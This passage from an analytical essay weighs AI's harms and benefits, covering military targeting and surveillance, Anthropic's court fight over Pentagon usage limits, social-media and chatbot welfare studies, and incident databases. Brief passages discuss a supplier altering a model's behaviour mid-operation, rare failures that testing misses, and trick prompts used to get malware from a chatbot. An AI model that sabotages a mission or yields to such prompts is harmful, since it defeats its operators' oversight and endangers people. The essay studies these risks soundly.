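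Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, according to Fortune. This is weak evidence, because a cloud company can see little of what its customers do. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military, though in early 2024 it had removed a ban on military use from its usage policy (*Probes Reveal Depth of Big Tech Complicity in Israel's AI-Driven Gaza Slaughter*). Its denial doesn't contradict the AP's reporting, because Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models.

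On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms prohibit such use, and it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25, Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

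Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. It did not confirm the most serious allegation, that the military had used the calls to choose bombing targets. Capital Brief notes that Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services.

The withdrawal shows that a supplier can act against a harmful use without reading its customer's files. How much it protected people depends on what the unit did next. If the unit moved its recordings to another company's servers, the surveillance continued at a slightly higher cost.

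### Why a small error rate produces many wrong names

Suppose an army uses software to look for enemy fighters among a million residents of a city, of whom 1,000 are fighters. The software flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It finds 900 fighters, but 1% of the other 999,000 people is 9,990, so about eleven of every twelve people on the list are innocent. In general:

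**share of flags that are correct = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)**

Here *b* is the *base rate*, the share of people screened who are fighters; *t* is the share of fighters the software flags; and *f* is the share of non-fighters it flags. The same software does much better if the army screens only people it already has separate reasons to suspect.

| People screened | Fighters among them | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
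|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 residents | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 10,000 existing suspects | 800 | 720 | 92 | 89% |

Militaries usually promise that a person will check each name. If reviewers of the longer list kept every real fighter and rejected 90% of the innocent people, 999 innocent people would remain, more than half of the names left. To reduce the innocent share to one in twenty, reviewers would have to reject about 99.5% of the innocent people. Their rate of false accusations would have to be lower than the software's, even though every innocent person they reviewed would be someone the software had already wrongly flagged.

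They would also need time. One person spending two minutes on each name could review all 10,890 in about nine weeks, but spending two hours on each would take eleven people a year. An army that bought the software to find targets faster will be tempted to allow only two minutes per name.

Human review also helps less when the reviewer relies on the same evidence as the software. Someone who reads a mistranslated call will probably draw the same wrong conclusion as the software. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed after face-recognition software matched his driving-licence photo to a still from a shop's security video. Before the arrest, a security contractor had picked Williams's photo out of a line-up of six, but the contractor hadn't witnessed the theft and had only watched the same video.

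Police searches of large databases have the same weakness as the army's. If software compares a suspect's picture with 5 million faces and wrongly matches one in 100,000, it will flag about 50 innocent people and at most one thief. An army can't undo bombing the wrong person, whereas the police can usually correct a wrong match before it does lasting damage, though Williams spent more than a day in custody.

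### Anthropic's two conditions

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to wage war autonomously. It also argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

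Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026 and gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. Law enforcement agencies lost access too, because the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the border and immigration police, moved to block Anthropic's tools.

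Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3, under two laws. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### Is an influential supplier a security risk?

The government argues that a supplier can be dangerous without being disloyal. Once commanders rely on a model, people could die if it fails in the middle of an operation. The supplier decides how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon can't fully inspect the result. If the supplier also objects to some lawful missions, commanders can't be sure the next version will carry them out.

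Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made this case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting, and cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. He later said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its bans. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the government's position on similar grounds, arguing that a company may decline the military's business but creates uncertainty if it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

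Anthropic replied that it has no back door or kill switch. A deployed model doesn't change on its own, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Amodei also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation the executive had asked about.

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. By then the government had backed away from the claim of back-door access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. Their conduct suggested that they didn't regard the company as a saboteur. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei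 that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. In May, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government was also trying to work out how to adopt Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation 2–1. The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a kill switch didn't settle the matter, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a supplier that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product (ABC News, *Federal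 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The rulings are partly compatible, because the two laws define the risk differently and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But they disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for Anthropic's speech, while the appeals court found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

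The appeals court's point about new versions is stronger than Michael's claim about back doors. Testing would probably reveal a model that refused whole categories of mission, but it could miss one that failed only in rare conditions. Any company's model could fail this way, even if its maker had agreed to all lawful uses. The danger is therefore a better reason to test every model and keep a second supplier ready than to bar a company that stated its limits openly. However, the court held that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow review of every use.

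On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Pentagon's head "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials support the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

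Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees, the designation under the 2018 law stands. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision.

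### When military AI saves lives and when it costs them

Defenders of military AI argue that it deters war, because a country that can find an invader's tanks quickly is a less attractive target. Suppose a war that would kill 20,000 people has a 5% chance of starting in a given year, which makes 1,000 expected deaths. If AI cuts the chance to 4%, expected deaths fall to 800. But if AI also makes the fighting deadlier, so that a war would kill 30,000, expected deaths rise to 1,200. Nobody can observe these probabilities, so people who disagree about deterrence can reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

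Defenders also argue that better intelligence makes strikes more precise, while critics object that it makes them more frequent. Both can be right. For example, an army might strike 100 targets a month and kill an average of three civilians each time, or 300 in all. With AI, it might kill an average of only two per strike but find targets so quickly that it carries out 250 strikes a month and kills 500 civilians. The AI would still save civilian lives overall if it shortened the war by more than 40%.

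The evidence from Gaza doesn't settle whether AI increased civilian deaths. The Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare* reports that health ministries in Gaza and Lebanon had counted more than 50,000 deaths when the AP published its investigation in February 2025, and that the rise in civilian deaths fuelled fears that AI was contributing to them. That total includes people killed in strikes that didn't involve AI. Without AI, the Israeli military might have struck fewer targets, or as many with worse information.

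The benefits and harms of surveillance are even harder to compare. A face search that finds a kidnapper does obvious good, while the harm from monitoring everyone is spread across many people who become a little more careful about whom they call or which protests they join. Most of them never learn that they were watched. Critics therefore emphasize rights and accountability. After a wrongful strike, the commander can blame the analyst, the analyst can blame the software, and the software's maker can say its contract kept it from seeing how the software was used. The victims are often foreigners who can't vote the government out and have little chance of suing the company.

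The buyer may not count those victims at all. Suppose a system saves 100 of a country's own soldiers and leads to 150 additional civilian deaths on the other side. A government that counts only its own people would see 100 lives saved, while counting everyone equally gives a net loss of 50. The system does net harm if a foreign civilian's life counts for more than two-thirds as much as a soldier's. In cases of lawful self-defence, many people would give less weight to the deaths of invading troops than to those of the people they attack, but that reasoning doesn't extend to civilians.

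The effect of a supplier's refusal, like that of an army's use of AI, depends on what would happen otherwise. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors and that none of them had raised the same concerns. If another company provides an equally good model without the two bans, Anthropic's refusal protects nobody directly. If the replacement is less reliable, the refusal could lead to more mistaken strikes, unless the military lets the model decide less.

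## Measuring what a system is worth to its users

AI's effects are easier to study in consumer products than in war. Researchers can pay people to give up TikTok or ChatGPT for a few weeks and see what changes, but they can't rerun a war without AI to see who would have lived. These studies estimate users' net gain, which is one part of a product's overall effect on society. For some products, the estimate is positive if people quit one at a time but negative if everyone quits together.

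### Why revenue and usage mislead

Most people pay nothing for a feed or a chatbot, so revenue leaves out most of the value they get from it. Usage is a better but imperfect guide. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) found that regular users of AI tools valued them more than infrequent users did. But usage also rises when a feed becomes more "moreish", as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and it can fall when a chatbot answers correctly on the first attempt instead of the third. Neither revenue nor usage shows how well people would manage without the product.

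### What people would want for giving it up

Economists usually measure what a system is worth to its users with *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment for which a person would give it up. Someone who values a $20 subscription at $50 would give it up for $30, because cancelling also saves the $20. The payment therefore equals consumer surplus.

In March 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The share who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average valuation, which came to $124.50 a month. The total follows from:

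**yearly consumer surplus = average monthly valuation × number of users × 12**

With 115 million adult users, the total is $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Consumers worldwide spent only about $14 billion on these tools in 2025. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate of $97 billion for 2024. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest figure, $183 billion for July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, while the average valuation fell slightly.

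A minority of users accounts for most of this value. In March, the median valuation was about $11, meaning half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for that much. If everyone valued the tools at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion. But 12% of users refused even $500, the highest offer. The average would be about $60 higher if those people would have needed $1,000, and about $36 lower if they would have settled for $200.

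Respondents might well have settled for less, because the offers were hypothetical and they gave up no real money by refusing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that any bias probably affected both surveys, which makes the growth in estimated value more reliable than its level. The method also can't produce a negative valuation, because someone who would be glad to be rid of AI just accepts $1.

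The question was about losing all AI tools at once. Respondents used 2.6 tools on average, so most people would lose much less value if only one were taken away. An operator therefore can't claim its market share of the $172 billion as the value its own chatbot adds.

### Why being the only one absent matters

A willingness-to-accept question measures how much someone would need to be paid to give up a product while everyone else keeps it. A student who wants $55 to leave TikTok may want part of it for the lost entertainment and part for being left out when everyone else talks about what they saw there. TikTok's popularity created the second harm, but standard consumer surplus counts avoiding it as a benefit of TikTok.

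In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues separated the two in experiments with American college students in the summer of 2023. Their main sample included 371 TikTok users, 336 students who didn't use TikTok and, in a second round, 235 Instagram users.

Student users valued four weeks without the platform in three situations. In the first, only they would leave. In the second, the researchers would also ask all other participating students at their university to leave in exchange for payment. In the third, each student chose whether all participants, including themselves, should leave, with the others receiving just enough money to compensate them. Students who wanted this said how much money they would forgo for it. A series of choices between two options narrowed each valuation to a $20 range.

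| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| If the student leaves alone | $55 | $47 |
| If others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| If everyone leaves together | –$24 | –$6 |

The negative figures mean that the average user would pay to have everyone leave. Among TikTok users, 60% were willing to pay something for this, as were 46% of Instagram users. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, in which people choose to use a product they would prefer did not exist.

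The value changes sign because the baseline changes:

**individual surplus = product market surplus − non-user utility**

Individual surplus, the usual measure, is $55 for TikTok. *Product market surplus* compares using TikTok with being on a campus where nobody has it, and is –$24. *Non-user utility* compares being without TikTok when everyone else has it with being on that same campus. Individual surplus is product market surplus minus non-user utility, so non-user utility must be –$79 (–24 – (–79) = 55). A student who joins TikTok when everyone else has it therefore gains $55 but is still $24 worse off than if TikTok had never come to campus.

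The three valuations can be arranged in a table like the one for the Layoff Trap:

| | Other students use TikTok | Other students don't |
|---|---|---|
| This student uses it | –$24 | +$39 |
| This student doesn't | –$79 | $0 |

As with automation, a voluntary agreement would tend to break down, because the student is better off using TikTok whatever the others do. The $39 may partly reflect the pleasure of being one of the few people on campus who can follow the latest trends.

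A company can raise individual surplus without improving its product. If a new feature made being off TikTok feel like a $90 loss instead of a $79 loss, TikTok's individual surplus would rise to $66, but its users would be no better off. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) warns that platforms can increase demand this way, for example by widening the divide between people with and without accounts.

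Students who didn't use TikTok would pay an average of $65 to have everyone else leave. Including them lowers the average from –$24 to –$43. However, non-users made up nearly half of the final sample but only about a third of the students who began the survey, partly because only users had to volunteer for a deactivation study. Weighting the results to match the original share gives about –$38. None of these figures includes the company's profit. TikTok would have to earn more than $38 per student in four weeks to make the total positive, which is probably far more than an app funded by advertising can earn.

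### How far to trust the students' answers

The researchers would have carried out a joint departure if two-thirds of a university's students had signed up, but no university reached that share. They acknowledge that their instructions, which made a joint departure sound likely, may approach deception. Participants in the second round put the chance of one at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely gave valuations that were at least as negative, which suggests that disbelief didn't cause the result.

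The wording of the questions doesn't seem to have caused this result either. When 272 students answered the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps, the average value stayed positive even if everyone gave them up together. Students could state a negative value only in the third situation, so Bursztyn and colleagues recalculated the first valuation as though everyone who would leave on their own without payment had valued access at –$210. The valuation was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

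The exact share of trapped users is less certain. Asked hypothetically whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. Instagram has more trapped users by this measure, but TikTok has more by the incentivised one. The incentivised question covers four weeks on one campus, while the hypothetical one covers the whole world indefinitely. Hypothetical questions can cover changes that no researcher could arrange, but a yes or no doesn't show how strongly someone feels.

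The students also don't represent all users. Most were women, and only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who declined, 39% would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who took part. The true average for students is therefore probably less negative than the experiments found, and could be positive for Instagram. The experiments are good evidence that many students are trapped, but they provide little evidence about older adults.

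Bursztyn and colleagues asked Instagram and TikTok users who preferred a world without the platform why they stayed. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, mentioned by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. A third of these TikTok users mentioned addiction, an internality that could harm them even if nobody else used the app.

### Whether chatbots are a trap

The $172 billion estimate for generative AI doesn't account for traps, because it is based on how much each person would want to be paid to stop using it while everyone else continues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate is not a full welfare analysis and leaves out externalities. Nobody appears to have repeated the full trap experiment with chatbots.

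*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), published in a scientific journal in 2026, is the closest study. In its main experiment, 993 American parents said how much they would pay for a three-month premium chatbot subscription, worth $60, for their teenager. Each parent answered for four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in 100 would receive either the subscription or money, depending on their answer. The average amount was about $11, or more than 60%, higher when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did.

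About half of the parents also read that high school students who had used unrestricted AI did nearly 20% worse in quantitative reasoning when later tested without it. Reading this made them more pessimistic about AI's effect on children's skills but had almost no effect on what they would pay. It did raise the share who would prefer that no student use AI from 44% to 57%. Many parents seem to be buying AI mainly so that their child doesn't fall behind.

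Follow-up experiments count against another possible explanation, that popularity persuaded parents AI was a better product. Telling parents that more teenagers used AI did not significantly change their opinion of its quality or their support for a ban. But the parents never put a price on removing AI for everyone, so the study can't show whether AI's overall value to families is negative.

Support for a ban also depends on which evidence parents have seen. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) randomly allowed or forbade 211 undergraduates to use AI and found that access improved learning. Essay quality, for example, was 0.24 standard deviations higher. Parents who had read about that experiment might have been less keen on a ban.

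Some of the $172 billion may reflect the same fear of falling behind. People who use AI for work value it more, and part of that extra value could come from keeping up with colleagues who also use it. Other uses, such as getting help with a recipe, are more like using a navigation app and don't obviously harm people who don't use AI. Researchers could learn how much of the total comes from each by asking users what they would want if everyone in their workplace or school gave up AI together.

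### Taking the product away

Deactivation experiments measure how people fare without a product. For the largest, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to leave the platform for six weeks. The others got $25 to leave for only the first week, so that both groups experienced deactivation.

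People who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. These effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 would move someone from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. By comparison, psychological treatments improve emotional state by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

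One reason may be that people replaced the platforms with other apps, which took up all the time freed by leaving Instagram and most of the time freed by leaving Facebook. The experiment therefore compares using Instagram with using other apps, rather than with spending time offline.

Participants also left while most of their friends stayed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) warns that effects on individuals can differ greatly from effects on society, and cites a nationwide Facebook experiment in which the effect on society was more than five times the effect on individuals. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin came closer to measuring a collective effect by studying Facebook's arrival at US colleges in 2004 and 2005. They found that it worsened students' mental health, as Allcott and colleagues note, but Facebook had no news feed then.

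People can place a high monetary value on a product that makes them less happy. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) found that the median user wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, yet leaving improved people's wellbeing. A trap in which people stay because others do can't fully explain this, because someone who leaves while others stay should feel worse. People may overestimate how left out they will feel, or they may value news and contacts that don't make them happier.

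Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to chatbots in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They blocked AI assistants for 625 active ChatGPT users, for either two weeks or one day. The earlier four-week ChatGPT trial lacked this comparison because it had no group without a chatbot. The two-week group ended up 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

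Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks rather than for company. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help when they didn't have it. A chatbot can therefore reduce contact with other people even if nobody treats it as a friend.

The two-week break had no significant effect on emotional state or on time spent working. AI may still have helped at work, since people could have got less done in the same hours without it. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which excluded those who value AI most. The experiment is good evidence of a small social harm, but it doesn't show that the harm outweighs the benefits.

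Two weeks, or even six, may be too short to show the full effect of either product. People may need months to rebuild friendships or relearn a skill, and also to notice what they miss.

### Following users with surveys

Surveys can follow people for longer, but it is harder to separate cause from effect in their results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Greater use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with others. But lower wellbeing could also have led to greater use, as with heavy use in the four-week ChatGPT trial, and nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this loss, but adjustment can't replace random assignment. Allcott and colleagues tried standard non-experimental methods on their own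 Facebook and Instagram data and found that the errors could go in either direction.

Wellbeing measures can also show benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, the wellness app that didn't manipulate users who said goodbye. Students with access reported higher resilience, although their negative feelings didn't change significantly. Some of the benefit may have come from feeling supported or from knowing what the study hoped to find. Even so, the result suggests that an app designed for wellbeing can improve it.

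### Limits people set for themselves

If someone chooses to limit their own future use of an app, this suggests they don't endorse all of their current use. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) applied this idea in an experiment on smartphones and social media. People who could set limits on their future screen time used their phones substantially less. People who were temporarily paid to use social media less kept using it less after the payments ended, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. The paper used these results and a model of addiction to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

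Participants also reported that the limits and payments made them less likely to lose sleep because of their phones or use them to procrastinate, according to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, an account from the Stanford research institute SIEPR.

The 31% is a share of use, not of value. Suppose someone spends 100 minutes a day on an app but would prefer to spend 69, and that the net value of each extra minute falls at a constant rate, becoming negative after 69 minutes. The loss from the last 31 minutes is then (31/69)², or about 20%, of the gain from the first 69. Under the same assumptions, the app would do its user more harm than good only if self-control problems caused more than half of the use.

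The limits people set on their own use reveal only the problems they recognise. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how their current use would form habits. Limits also can't reveal a trap, because a student who would like everyone to leave TikTok might set no limit if cutting down alone would mean missing out.

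### When researchers overrule people's choices

Critics can object that it is paternalistic to call a product harmful when its users choose it freely. The objection applies most clearly to measures of mood. Someone may follow the news because they think they should, even though it makes them anxious. A researcher who counts only the anxiety ignores what that person values.

The objection has less force against self-imposed limits, because users choose those too. *Digital addiction*, a later policy paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), recommends helping people act on their own long-run preferences. But that still requires judging that a limit someone set in the morning should override their wish to scroll at midnight.

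The trap experiments also rely on users' own preferences. They offer students the option of everyone leaving together, which no individual normally has. Acting on the results would still overrule some people, since 40% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users were not willing to pay for that outcome. The median Instagram user valued the platform's presence on campus at $10, but the average was –$6. A vote among those users would therefore keep Instagram, even though the sum of their valuations favors removing it.

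## Measuring harm to everyone else and adding up the total

Researchers can ask TikTok users what they would pay to have everyone leave the platform, but they can't easily survey people who never used a product and may not know it affected them. Most of what is known about harm to these people comes from news reports of AI going wrong, which help explain how harm happens but are a poor guide to how much of it there is.

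### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, has collected public reports of harm and near misses involving AI since 2020. Its numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor that relies on software. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models then sort the events that involve AI into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. By September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, roughly eleven times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. Both projects cover the same world, so the gap comes from how they collect and count events.

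Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database to learn how AI causes harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that make sexual images of people without their consent |
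| Misuse | A user turns a system against its developer's intentions | Forum users clone celebrities' voices for hateful recordings |
| Attack on an AI system | Someone hacks or tricks the system | Hackers use trick prompts to get malware from a chatbot |
| AI failure | The system makes errors or is biased | Arkansas software miscalculates home care for more than 19% of people in a programme |
| Failure of human oversight | People accept bad output | Software flags 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious, and reviewers still reject more than half of those |
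| Integration harm | A working system does harm in the setting where someone installs it | Starbucks scheduling software cuts costs but makes workers' hours unpredictable |

AI failures contributed to 89 of 200 randomly sampled incidents, more than any other mechanism. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had misused an ordinary product or built a harmful one, because outsiders usually can't see which model a system uses.

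Integration harm best describes a system that does what its operator wants and still leaves people worse off, as Mark's feed did. Hoffmann suspects that the database contains too few such cases because they make dull news. Chicago police, for example, installed microphones that detect gunfire. An evaluation found that the alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, twice as often as before, which delayed their response to emergency calls, but no single delay would have looked like an AI incident.

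Other harms build up too slowly to appear in a database. Hoffmann's examples include the energy AI uses, students who rely on it too much, and companion apps that weaken friendships. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, has the same problem with emotional dependency, which rarely produces an event that a journalist could report.

### Why counts are not rates

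Booth (2026) reported in TIME that AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. These figures come from the AI Incident Database and sound like evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. But the number of records depends on three things:

**recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms reported**

The number of recorded harms can double even when each use of a product becomes half as harmful. This happens if people use the product three times as much and the share of harm that journalists report rises by a third.

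Incident reporting varies a great deal. *AI Incident Roundup* includes a cluster of cases from Kosovo because Atherton, the database's editor, searched for older local stories there. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases favour large, English-speaking companies. The paper also links more incidents to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, but a chatbot with a billion users would produce many incidents even if it were unusually safe. Changes over time are also hard to interpret because, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out, public interest in AI raises the number of reports, while familiarity may later lower it.

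Records also differ in severity. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records each attack once, however many victims it has. The 148 entries added to Atherton's database between May and July 2026 include 27 on scams and impersonation but only five on pricing, employment and profiling, although one pricing product can affect millions of tenants.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check news-based counts against better data. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and the total miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's collision reports with the news-based AI Incident Database month by month. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be a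 perfect match. Some mismatch is expected, because minor collisions must be reported to the state but usually don't make the news. Still, a regulator who followed only the news would have missed most of the changes in the official record. The number of news-based incidents stayed flat while the number per mile appeared to fall, although that fall was not statistically significant.

Nobody has to report a measure of chatbot use comparable to miles driven. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this use for Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They combined estimates of total use with OpenAI's figures on how many users have such conversations, then applied OpenAI's test results on how often its models respond badly.

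| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | down by almost half |

The database suggests a sixfold increase in danger, but by this estimate each conversation became safer while the total number of bad responses rose. The total matters as well as the rate, because a lower rate doesn't help the additional people harmed. The estimate is rough. It assumes that every chatbot performs like ChatGPT, and OpenAI's test results come from "challenging" conversations, so the true share of bad responses is probably lower in both years. A bad response also doesn't necessarily injure anyone. Mengesha and colleagues give only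 a 59% probability to their conclusion that use is growing while harm per use falls.

### The steps of a net account

Even a perfect count of harms would leave out the benefits. An analyst who wants to know whether a system does more harm than good has to go through these steps:

1. Choose a baseline and a period.
2. List everyone the system affects, including competitors and people it protects.
3. Estimate the effect on each group.
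4. Work out how much of each effect the system caused.
5. Convert the effects to a common unit.
6. Decide how much each person's gains and losses count.
7. Report a range, and say which uncertain numbers could change the sign.

News reports help least with the fourth step, attribution. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough to spot trends but not to trace causes. As before, only harm that would not have happened without the system counts against it. If 300 of an app's million users have a severe mental health crisis in a year, and the rate among similar non-users suggests that 200 would have had one anyway, the app caused 100.

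The word "similar" carries most of the weight in that calculation, because lonely people may be more likely both to use the app and to have a crisis. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes a standard check. If the rate among users is *R* times the rate among non-users, a hidden difference between the groups can explain the whole gap only if it raises both the chance of using the app and the chance of a crisis by a factor of at least:

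**R + √(R × (R − 1))**

Here *R* is 1.5, so the factor is about 2.4. For a companion app, loneliness could plausibly have an effect that large, so the app might have caused none of the 100 crises.

Attribution is also difficult when a harm has several causes. A scam may need both a cloned voice and a stolen list of phone numbers. By the test above, the voice-cloning software and the theft of the list each caused the whole loss. That is correct for judging the software alone, but adding up the harm from both counts the loss twice.

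### Choosing a unit

Money is a convenient unit because profits and consumer surplus are already measured in it. But people's willingness to pay depends on how much money they have, so the same injury counts for less if the victim is poor.

Health economists often use the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), which multiplies a length of time by the quality of life during it, from 0 for death to 1 for full health. An illness that lowers someone's quality of life from 0.9 to 0.6 for two years causes a loss of 0.6 QALYs, whether the patient is rich or poor. The unit can measure the harm from injuries and depression, but not from stolen savings or a lost friendship.

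A broader unit is the *wellbeing-year*, one point on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction for one person for one year. It can capture loneliness or worry that no doctor would diagnose. However, people get used to their circumstances, so someone who has lived under surveillance for years may report no loss.

Combining these units requires exchange rates, such as $100,000 for a QALY and $15,000 for a wellbeing-year. No experiment can find the correct rates, and doubling a rate doubles the dollar value of every harm measured in that unit. Mixing units can also cause double counting. If users would want $80 to give up an app partly because it cheers them up, adding the value of their better mood to the $80 would count that benefit twice.

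### A full account for a million users

This example uses an invented companion app with a million users. The baseline is a world without the app, where its users would spend more time with other apps and other people. All figures are for one year.

The company earns $20 million, but competitors lose $6 million in profit because some of their users switched to the app. Users would want $80 each on average to give up the app, or $80 million in total. About 200,000 of them stay up later than they meant to and, on reflection, would each pay $75 to undo it, for a total of $15 million. The 100 extra mental health crises each result in the loss of half a QALY, for a total loss valued at $5 million.

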